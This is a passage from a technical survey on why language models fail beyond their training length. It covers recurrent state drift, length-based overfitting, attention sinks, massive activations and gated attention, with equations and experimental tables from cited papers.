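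Unseen positions can also cause both of the other problems. In HiLS with RoPE, entropy had already changed by 2.37 at 16K, compared with 0.10 in HiLS with HoPE, even though both select the same number of blocks. The RoPE version also ranked the right block first for only 8% of questions, down from 97%. NoPE's loss of accuracy was milder. On the task with several similar facts, it still placed 96% of the relevant passages among its top eight blocks at 64K, but ranked only 27.5% of them first.

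The exact lengths at which each problem appears will differ in larger models with other bases and training windows. RoPE itself may also have more than one fault. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that, in Llama-style models with about a billion parameters, YaRN combined with another change to the rotation speeds beat either method alone at every length tested, up to 128K tokens.

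## Recurrent state drift and overfitting to the training length

Recurrent language models such as Mamba read one token at a time and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size, so a longer text takes more steps but no more memory. They have no position index and no softmax over the context, so unseen positions and attention dispersion cannot affect them. Many still fail on texts longer than those they were trained on, because the numbers in the state can leave the range they had during training.

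### A state that keeps changing

At each token $t$, a layer updates its state $h_t$ and computes an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input. The transition matrix $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads its output from the state. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so each entry of the state decays at its own rate. The state normally starts at zero.

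Suppose one entry of the state starts at 0, keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its value at each step, and always receives an input of 1. It approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the limit is 100, and the entry gets close within a few hundred tokens. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, the limit is 10,000, and the entry is about 1,850 after 2,048 tokens and 5,590 after 8,192. A model trained on 2,048-token sequences has not been trained to use the larger value.

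Recurrent models often fail less severely than attention models on text longer than their training length. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tests models trained on 1,024-token sequences on finding a passkey hidden in a longer text. The Mamba model found it 76% of the time at 2K tokens and 22% at 16K, while the attention model with RoPE found it 12% and 0% of the time at those lengths. Performance on longer text also depends on the recurrent model's exact design. In *Mamba-3* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 model predicts text well far beyond its training length, but a Mamba-2 model of the same size does not.

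### The unexplored-states hypothesis

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes the unexplored-states hypothesis, which is that a model fails on long texts when its training covered only some of the states that such texts produce. The model's prediction depends only on the current token and the state. Tokens late in a text are much like those early in it, but the states may be different. With enough training, the model overfits to the states that occurred during training.

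In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters and a training window of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. A few heads in certain layers caused the increase, while most stayed stable. The amount of training mattered too. An 85-million-parameter model with a window of 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer texts only after training on about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount a common rule recommends for its size.

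To find out which part of the context was to blame, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu defined a measure called Effective Remembrance. It compares the model's next-token probabilities $q$ given the full context with those given only the tokens from position $t$ onwards:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \bigl|\,q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T})\,\bigr|$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result lies between 0 and 1. If dropping the early tokens moves the probabilities of two candidate words from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the value is 0.3. In ordinary text, tokens thousands of positions back should hardly affect the next word. But with $T$ = 8,192, a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters had high values even for very small $t$, so its predictions depended strongly on the first few tokens. The measure does not show which prediction is better, but the same model's perplexity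 also rose beyond the training window.

### Training from other starting states

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, a model should improve when it trains on short texts from more varied starting states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested four ways of choosing the starting state, each with 100 further training steps on Mamba-2 models:

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
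|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | slight gain | no gain | no gain |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large gain | large gain | still fails |
| Final state of an unrelated text (state passing) | works to 32K | works to 32K | works to 32K |
| Final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | works to 32K | works to 32K | works to 32K |

Results improved as the starting states came closer to real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. The last method, truncated backpropagation through time, cuts a long text into chunks and sends no gradients across the cuts. It did no better than state passing, so the models did not need to train on long texts.

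State passing exposes a model to states from far beyond its training window. Each training text starts from a final state of the previous batch, but has a 10% chance of starting from zero instead. A state therefore passes through an average of ten texts, or about 20,000 tokens, before it is reset. Training Mamba-2 models this way for 500 steps, about 0.1% of their original training, extended their usable length from 2K to 128K tokens. Mamba-1 models were trained for 1,000 steps.

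A model could keep its perplexity steady by ignoring everything older than 2,048 tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested retrieval. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token texts with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a passkey without error in texts of 256K tokens.

### Why a large state is not the fault

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that a model needs states whose distribution stops changing, whatever their size. After state passing repaired the 130-million-parameter model, its state norm was larger than the original's at almost every position, and some heads had a larger spread too. But the spread stayed nearly constant after position 2,048 instead of continuing to rise. The original model's failure therefore can't be explained by its state growing too large. A fixed limit on the norm could flag the repaired model while missing the original.

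Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, reached a similar result with models that read labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows. After training on at most 1,000 rows, the recurrent versions started to get worse at about two to four times that number. They looked more closely at linear attention, whose state is a matrix $S$ that gains a product of a value vector and a key vector at every step. Pure addition can make the norm grow without bound while the matrix keeps its shape, as *FG²-GDN* (2026) points out. But when Schnurr and colleagues trained the model with a normalized state, it still failed on long tables.

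The state's direction did change along with accuracy. The measure was cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, between each state and the state after 1,000 rows on the same data. The states drifted steadily away from that reference state, most strongly in the deeper layers. In a version where every row could draw on the whole table, the state settled in a stable direction and accuracy held up.

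### The spectrum of the transition matrix

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, look for the cause in the transition matrix. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix, which make up its spectrum, are simply its entries. In Mamba each one has the form

$$\lambda_t = e^{-\Delta_t \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed decay rate and $\Delta_t$ a step size that the layer computes from the current token. For a constant $\lambda$ and independent inputs of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the state entry settles at $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$. This is about 5 times the input variance for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 5,000 times for $\lambda = 0.9999$.

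Lu and colleagues argue that eigenvalues near 1 make the state explode on long inputs and eigenvalues near 0 make it vanish. Both terms are too strong. Any $\lambda$ below 1 gives a finite limit, though a slow entry may reach it only long after the training window. (Their formula for the limit tends to zero with $\lambda$, but the update equation always leaves the newest input in the state. Only the memory of earlier inputs vanishes.)

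Their measurements are consistent with a finite limit on the state's size. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters reading books, the largest state norm in any layer was 161 at 2K tokens, 876 at 8K and 1,241 at 16K, and then stayed near that level up to 64K. Perplexity rose from 9.5 at 2K to 116 at 16K, 634 at 32K and 1,479 at 64K. If these figures average over every token in the context, perplexity was about 3,500 both for the tokens between 16K and 32K and for those between 32K and 64K, so the predictions apparently stopped getting worse after the state norm leveled off.

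The proposed remedy multiplies the decay rates $\alpha$ by one factor per layer and leaves all other weights unchanged. An earlier method, MambaExtend, scales $\Delta_t$ instead. This has the same effect on the decay, but it also changes how strongly the layer writes new inputs to its state, because Mamba multiplies them by $\Delta_t$. Lu and colleagues chose the factors for both methods using 20 samples of the target length. At 64K tokens, perplexity was 4.7 with scaled $\alpha$ and 27.5 with scaled $\Delta_t$. On the first-generation Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, scaling $\Delta_t$ worked better from 2K to 32K tokens, but at 64K its perplexity was 1,648, compared with 19 for scaling $\alpha$.

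The calibrated and original perplexities may not be comparable. Calibration also cut perplexity from 9.5 to 4.4 at 2K tokens, where the original model works normally, and one scaling factor per layer is unlikely to improve a working model that much. The gain was more modest on LongBench, a set of realistic long-context tasks. The average score of a model with 2.7 billion parameters rose from 8.8 to 13.6 with scaled $\Delta_t$ and to 15.0 with scaled $\alpha$.

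Both explanations trace the failure to states that differ from those in training. Lu and colleagues want to correct the decay so that the state norm stays stable, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu want to train the whole model on the states that long texts produce. These views are compatible because the spectrum governs how far the state moves after the training window, and training determines whether the rest of the network can use the resulting state. They disagree about the norm. The model repaired with state passing had larger norms, which is strong evidence against treating magnitude as the cause. However, state passing also steadied the spread of the state, so the experiment does not show whether the model improved because its dynamics were better or because it could make better use of unfamiliar states.

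### Newer recurrent designs

State passing does not help every recurrent model. Schnurr and colleagues found that it reduced the failure in gated linear attention but lowered the overall performance of DeltaNet. For a key $k_t$, the state already holds the value $S_{t-1}k_t$, and DeltaNet moves it part of the way towards the new value $v_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

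The network outputs the write strength $\beta_t$. DeltaNet learned to lower it as more rows arrived, but only to a level that suited tables of 1,000 rows, so later rows overwrote too much. Schnurr and colleagues multiplied $\beta_t$ by $256/(t+256)$, which is 0.20 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. The model then kept improving beyond 1,000 rows and lost only a little accuracy at the greatest lengths.

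With all the weights frozen, Schnurr and colleagues used gradient descent to search directly for a good state for 128,000 rows. The state they found gave better predictions than a softmax attention model of similar size. The fixed-size state therefore had enough room, but the normal updates did not reach a good one.

Language models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear now contain linear attention layers, but their technical reports contain little about how to extend these layers to long contexts. In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay factor to DeltaNet's update. They count the directions of the state that keep at least $1/e$, or 37%, of their content over a given distance. Keeping that much over 131,072 tokens requires an average decay factor of at least 0.99999 per token.

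Before further training on long texts, Liu and colleagues' method adjusts the weights that compute the decay factor so that more directions decay slowly. It then lowers the learning rate of those weights. A model extended from 8K to 128K tokens in two stages had an average RULER score of 55.2 with the method and 52.4 with the same training without it. This approach is partly the opposite of Lu and colleagues', which shrinks the eigenvalues closest to 1. Slow decay preserves facts from much earlier in the text, but it also lets the state keep changing after the training window. Liu and colleagues can use more of it because their models then train at the longer length.

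### Transformers and longer training

Longer training also harms length extrapolation in transformers, as Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 2K-token texts for about 80,000 steps and tested them on RULER at 4K and 8K. With weight decay, performance peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps, then fell until the model could no longer extrapolate. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but performance fell to almost half that level by the end of training. These results come from the best of three runs in each setting.

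Weight decay normally guards against overfitting, so its harmful effect here is surprising. Unseen rotation angles are an unlikely cause, because the models used a position encoding chosen for good extrapolation instead of RoPE. Vasylenko and colleagues call the problem length-based overfitting. It resembles the overfitting to positions in NoPE models, but the experiments do not show exactly what the models overfit to.

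Dropout, another standard guard against overfitting, did help, but only in the right place. During training it sets a random share $p$ of the entries of a vector to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$, which preserves their average. Transformers usually apply it to a block's output just before adding that output to the residual stream. The next RMSNorm then receives a vector with the same average but a larger mean square, so it divides by too much. For very wide layers and under simplifying assumptions, the average input to the next matrix shrinks by the factor

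$$c = \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean square of the block's output divided by that of the residual stream after the addition. With $p = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the factor is 0.91. Once training ends and dropout is off, the average input is about 10% larger than the one the matrix learned to handle.

Applying dropout after RMSNorm removes this mismatch in the average but increases the variance during training. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore also propose variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which rescales and shifts the remaining values to keep the average and variance nearly unchanged.

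They tested these versions on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from a checkpoint with a 4K training window. They limited attention in its RoPE layers to the most recent 4K tokens, left attention unrestricted in the layers without position encoding, and trained the model on another billion tokens at the same 4K length. The table gives accuracy in percent, with $p = 0.3$ for all dropout versions. The single-fact test is the simplest retrieval task in RULER.

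| Further training | Single fact, 8K | Single fact, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before RMSNorm | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after RMSNorm | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

With dropout after RMSNorm, the model achieved perfect retrieval at 64 times the training length, but its accuracy on the full RULER benchmark had fallen by about two thirds at eight times the training length. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1, or to 77.8 with VPAD. The model with weight decay scored best at the training length of 4K but almost zero at 8K, so testing only at 4K would have favoured a model that failed on slightly longer inputs.

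Dropout after RMSNorm also helped a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and a 2K window. Its single-fact accuracy at 16K rose from 0% to 100%, and its RULER score at 8K rose from 8.5 to 18.0. Because this model has no softmax attention, the gains suggest that length-based overfitting is separate from dispersion. A test that combined remedies for the two problems also supports this. On tasks that require learning from many examples in a 128K-token context, a SmolLM3 model trained at 8K scored 66.1 with VPAD alone and 74.1 when its attention logits also grew with length.

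## Attention sinks and massive activations

Transformer language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Limiting the cache to the most recent thousand or so tokens is a simple way to keep the distances between tokens within the range seen in training. But *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that several models fail as soon as the first few tokens of the text leave the cache.

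With only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The effect was larger in MPT-7B, where keeping four initial tokens reduced perplexity from 460 to 15, than in Falcon-7B, where it fell from 17.9 to 12.1.

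StreamingLLM, the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache and assigns each token's position by its place there. It gave stable predictions on texts of up to 4 million tokens. It does not lengthen the model's context window, because the model still cannot use the discarded text.

The first tokens matter because they are attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention whatever their meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. Sinks also occur in image models, usually on patches of plain background.

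Suppose an attention head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and the remaining 0.1 to all the others combined. Its output is then about a tenth of the weighted average of the other value vectors. If the software discards the first token, softmax scales the remaining weights up tenfold, and the output becomes about ten times larger. When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive activations outside their training range because an extreme value was removed.

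### From a large activation to a sink

Sink tokens usually also carry massive activations, which are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and confined to a few tokens and channels. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced how Llama and Qwen models produce these values and how attention heads use them.

The process begins in one or two early feed-forward blocks. As described earlier, such a block multiplies two linear functions of its input, one of which first passes through SiLU. For the tokens in question, SiLU changes its input very little. In a few channels, the weights of the two linear functions are also nearly parallel, so their product is almost a square. The output in such a channel $k$ is approximately

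$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $u$ is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a large number that the trained weights determine.

The square makes the block very selective about the direction of $\tilde h$. With 4,096 channels and all gains equal to 1, $\tilde h$ has length 64. The squared term is 1,024 if the cosine between $\tilde h$ and $u$ is 0.5, but 1.6 if the cosine is 0.02, which is typical of an unrelated direction. The affected channels share nearly the same direction $u$, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

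Almost any token in the first position ends up with a vector pointing along $u$. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns its vector towards $u$. Sun and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position, and in all seven models at least 98% of the tokens produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Periods and line breaks are exceptions because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they behave like a first token.

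After an early block adds the large values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network. At each block's input, RMSNorm limits the large channels and shrinks the rest almost to zero. The large channels keep nearly the same proportions to one another, so the normalized vector is almost the same for every affected token, whatever the token means.

Attention heads can use this near-constant vector as a fixed reference point. Its key depends on only a few rows of the key matrix and hardly changes between prompts. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. This key then gets the highest logit by a wide margin, and its token becomes a sink. No sink forms in heads where the queries lie closer to ordinary keys.

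Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the massive activations appear in block 4 and disappear in block 62. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, they appear in block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. Checking only the final vector would therefore miss them.

### Separating the two phenomena

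Massive activations can produce sinks through this sequence. To test whether sinks require them, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. The third column below gives the sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong sink.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
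|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

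An extra RMSNorm on each block's output limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. It removed most of the massive activations but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh applies a bounded S-shaped function to each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others. Using it reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61%. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks, since the models still used the first token as a sink through some other mechanism.

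The experiment on training positions reduced attention sinks without reducing massive activations. When the loss counted only predictions made with at least about a thousand tokens of context, the sink ratio fell to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that puts its spare attention on the first token can ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words.

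The quadratic amplifier is not essential either. Models whose feed-forward blocks were linear, or were replaced by attention blocks, still developed activations of 688 and 637 and had more sinks than the standard model. They built up the large values gradually over several layers.

Massive activations and attention sinks are also loosely connected in other models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This order is consistent with the idea that massive activations help to form sinks in standard models. The two are less closely aligned in models that mix softmax attention with linear attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens in these models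 have lower and less stable activation rankings, and that the largest activation moves between tokens more often from one layer to the next.

### Why training produces sinks

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. A head can avoid disturbing the residual stream by placing that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

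*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows that softmax normalization alone can force a sink to form. The proof covers a deliberately simple task in which the model must act only at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. Any single-layer softmax model with low enough error on this task must attend strongly to a sink from every non-trigger position. In the accompanying experiment, a trained softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the first token from those positions. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, learned the task about equally well without a sink.

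In image models, researchers have tested directly whether sinks let a head do nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, start from a limit on the sink's value vector $v_s$. If a head gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight and its output has length at most $\delta$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 10$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.63.

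Many sinks in DINOv2, a large image model, fit this description, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting those vectors to zero barely changed the final representations of the image patches. Giving the sinks ordinary value vectors, or preventing heads from attending to them, changed the representations much more. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token, and removing their contribution changed the result. Fesser and colleagues call these broadcast sinks because they distribute shared information. The two kinds look alike in a map of attention weights, so high attention to one token does not prove that a head is idle.

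A second account of attention sinks is based on the network's depth. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attention to the first token reduces this over-mixing. This account is compatible with the first, because a head that outputs almost nothing also does little mixing, but it emphasizes a benefit to the whole network rather than a constraint on each head.

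The experiments by Sun and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on over-mixing. Replacing feed-forward blocks with attention blocks, which adds mixing, raised the sink ratio from 46% to 74%. This is consistent with the over-mixing account. However, an older type of feed-forward block, which adds no mixing between tokens, raised it to 69%. Longer contexts also give each head more tokens to average, yet increasing the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42% to 46%.

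### Massive activations and gradients

Neither account explains why the activations become so large. RMSNorm removes their overall scale before any block uses them, so growth beyond a certain size barely changes the output. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that the size matters during training, when gradients pass backwards through the network.

Attention weights direct gradients as well as information. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

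$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} w_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $w_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. Suppose 2,000 tokens each give half their weight to the first token. The weights in its sum then add up to 1,000, while those of the other tokens add up to about 0.5 on average. The gradients $g_t$ partly cancel, but the first token can still receive a very large total. In language models from several families, Chen and colleagues found gradients at the first token typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

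A long residual vector weakens this gradient as it passes back through RMSNorm. RMSNorm's output depends only on the direction of its input, and the same small change rotates a long vector less than a short one. If the vector is a thousand times longer, the gradient becomes about a thousand times smaller. Massive activations could therefore protect earlier layers from the gradients that accumulate at sinks.

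To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the model another way to weaken those gradients. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}$$

where each head learns its own constant $C$. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so this factor is small for them and close to 1 for tokens with long value vectors. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank considerably.

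V-scale also changes the values, which could have caused the reduction, so another version changed only the gradients. It also made the massive activations much smaller while keeping most of the sinks. This is strong evidence that gradients contribute to the growth of massive activations, at least in Llama-style models of this size.

The experiment on training positions fits the gradient account less well. Fewer heads had a strong sink in that experiment, which should have reduced the gradient at the first token, but the activations grew tenfold. The sink ratio counts only heads above a threshold, so it does not measure how much gradient the first token received. Still, sinks alone probably do not determine how large the activations become.

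A 1-billion-parameter model with V-scale scored about as well as the standard version on common benchmarks. When YaRN extended its context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, it found the right one of several similar facts 62.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the standard model. Results on harder tests with a single hidden fact were mixed.

### Emergence in a single layer

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace attention sinks and massive activations to one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector has an ordinary size until layer 7, where it suddenly grows hundreds of times larger. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarges the channels with the largest gains, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the result. From then on, the vector keeps nearly the same direction in every layer and for every input.

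This closely matches the mechanism described above, except that Sun and colleagues found two such blocks in some models. For example, Qwen2.5 7B adds large values in blocks 8 and 10, which are in different layers.

The two papers differ more on what causes sinks. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks arise because the first token's vector collapses into a fixed direction, not because of softmax. The models with DynamicTanh are evidence against this as a general explanation, since they had more sinks but no massive activations. The fixed direction may produce the sinks in standard models, while softmax makes them useful.

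Shi and colleagues also measured how much a trained model depends on this vector. From layer 7 onwards, they set some of the vector's channels to zero before each attention block, starting with those with the largest RMSNorm gains. They then averaged the model's scores over five question-answering benchmarks.

| Channels set to zero | Average score, no retraining | Average score, fine-tuned with the change |
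|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Removing the channels with the largest gains made almost no difference, and the slight improvements are too small to mean much. Removing all the channels cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, from 54% to 28%, close to guessing. The first token's key was then zero, so its logit was zero for every query, and heads could no longer raise that logit to place unused attention weight on the token. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the model had relied on this vector but could learn to work without it.

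Earlier research had compared massive activations to constants that a model adds on its own. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models with explicit learned constants in their attention layers did not develop massive activations.

### Gated attention

Massive activations reduce accuracy in low-bit formats and can set off false alarms in monitors that flag large values. Clipping them in a trained model is risky because the model may depend on them. It is safer to prevent them by training the model with another way for an attention head to output nothing.

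Gated attention does this by multiplying the output $y$ of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(W\tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector of the current token, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

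Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters (about 2.5 billion active per token), trained on 400 billion tokens. The second column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Weight on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
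|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate for each channel | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every token | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

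The two most effective gates reduced the largest activation by about 91% and the first token's share of attention by 90% and 84%. In both, each head computes its own gate from the current token. A gate on the value vectors reduced the activations nearly as much but left almost 30% of the attention on the first token, which is further evidence that massive activations can be reduced without eliminating the attention sink.

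Removing sinks explains only part of the gain in quality. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5, and so cannot switch a head off, left the sink almost intact but still achieved about half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute such gains to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the gains, because adding attention heads or other components to the ungated model lowered perplexity to 5.953 at best, and the version of the gate with one number per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

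Gating also made training more stable. In one setting with a high learning rate, the ungated model diverged, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.08.

Its effect on long contexts depends on how developers extend the context window. Qiu and colleagues first trained models on 32K-token texts with a higher RoPE base, then used YaRN to extend the models' context window to 128K tokens. The table shows the models' RULER scores.

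| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated, before YaRN | 88.89 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gated, before YaRN | 90.56 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Ungated, after YaRN | 82.90 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gated, after YaRN | 88.13 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

Before the YaRN extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32K, so the sink did little harm within the training window. YaRN then cut the ungated model's score at that length by more than half, but the gated model's by only about 7 points. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that changing the rotation speeds disturbs the logits that sinks depend on, whereas a gate does not depend on positions. The comparison does not separate the effect of removing the sink from the gate's other effects.

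Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in their 7-billion-parameter models. With a gate for each channel, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, while perplexity stayed about the same. Gates that did not depend on the current token, or depended only on its position, left sink ratios above 40%, so a useful substitute for a sink must respond to the context.

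Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested gating in models of about one million parameters and could not reproduce the effect. Changing only the training objective, however, removed almost all of the sink. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how gating works in large ones, but this one suggests that sinks depend on what a model is trained to do as well as on its architecture.

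In image models, gating removed the sinks that let heads do nothing but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Fesser and colleagues reduced the broadcast sinks by adding a separate path for information that all tokens share. Of the variants they tested, gating combined with this path scored best on tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image.

### Learned terms in the softmax denominator

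Another approach adds a term to the softmax denominator that does not belong to any token:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to less than 1. With $b = 0$, this method is softmax-off-by-one, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, every head learns its own $b$. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share that goes to the extra term and does not rescale the remaining weights.

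The extra term is equivalent to a gate. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that each new weight equals the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by

$$\sigma\Bigl(\log \sum_k e^{s_k} - b\Bigr)$$

The gate opens when the logits are high compared with $b$. Unlike the gate in gated attention, it has no learned matrix of its own and applies the same factor to every channel of the head.

This gate also depends on context length. Take $b = 8$ and the earlier example, in which a relevant token has a logit of 8 and all others have a logit of 0. With 1,024 tokens, the gate is 0.57 when the relevant token is present and 0.26 when it is not. With 131,072 tokens, none of them relevant, the gate is 0.98, so the head passes on almost its entire output. A term that absorbs unused weight at the training length may therefore stop doing so in a much longer context, unless the logits of irrelevant tokens are low enough.

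Such terms have also had mixed results within the training length. Xiao and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters and then dropped the first tokens from their caches. Perplexity was 27.9 for the ordinary model but 29,214 for the one with softmax-off-by-one, so that model evidently still relied on those tokens. They trained a third model with a learned sink token at the start of every text. Keeping that one token was enough for a perplexity of 18.0, while the ordinary model needed two or more initial tokens to get about as low.

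The AI company MiniMax tried a learned term like the one in gpt-oss. The term absorbed most of the unused attention weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports no clear or consistent improvement in perplexity, so MiniMax left the term out of its final design.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several other proposed replacements: Softpick, which changes softmax so that weights can be zero; Elastic-Softmax, which filters the weights after softmax; and a method that gates the value vectors.

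### Use in current models

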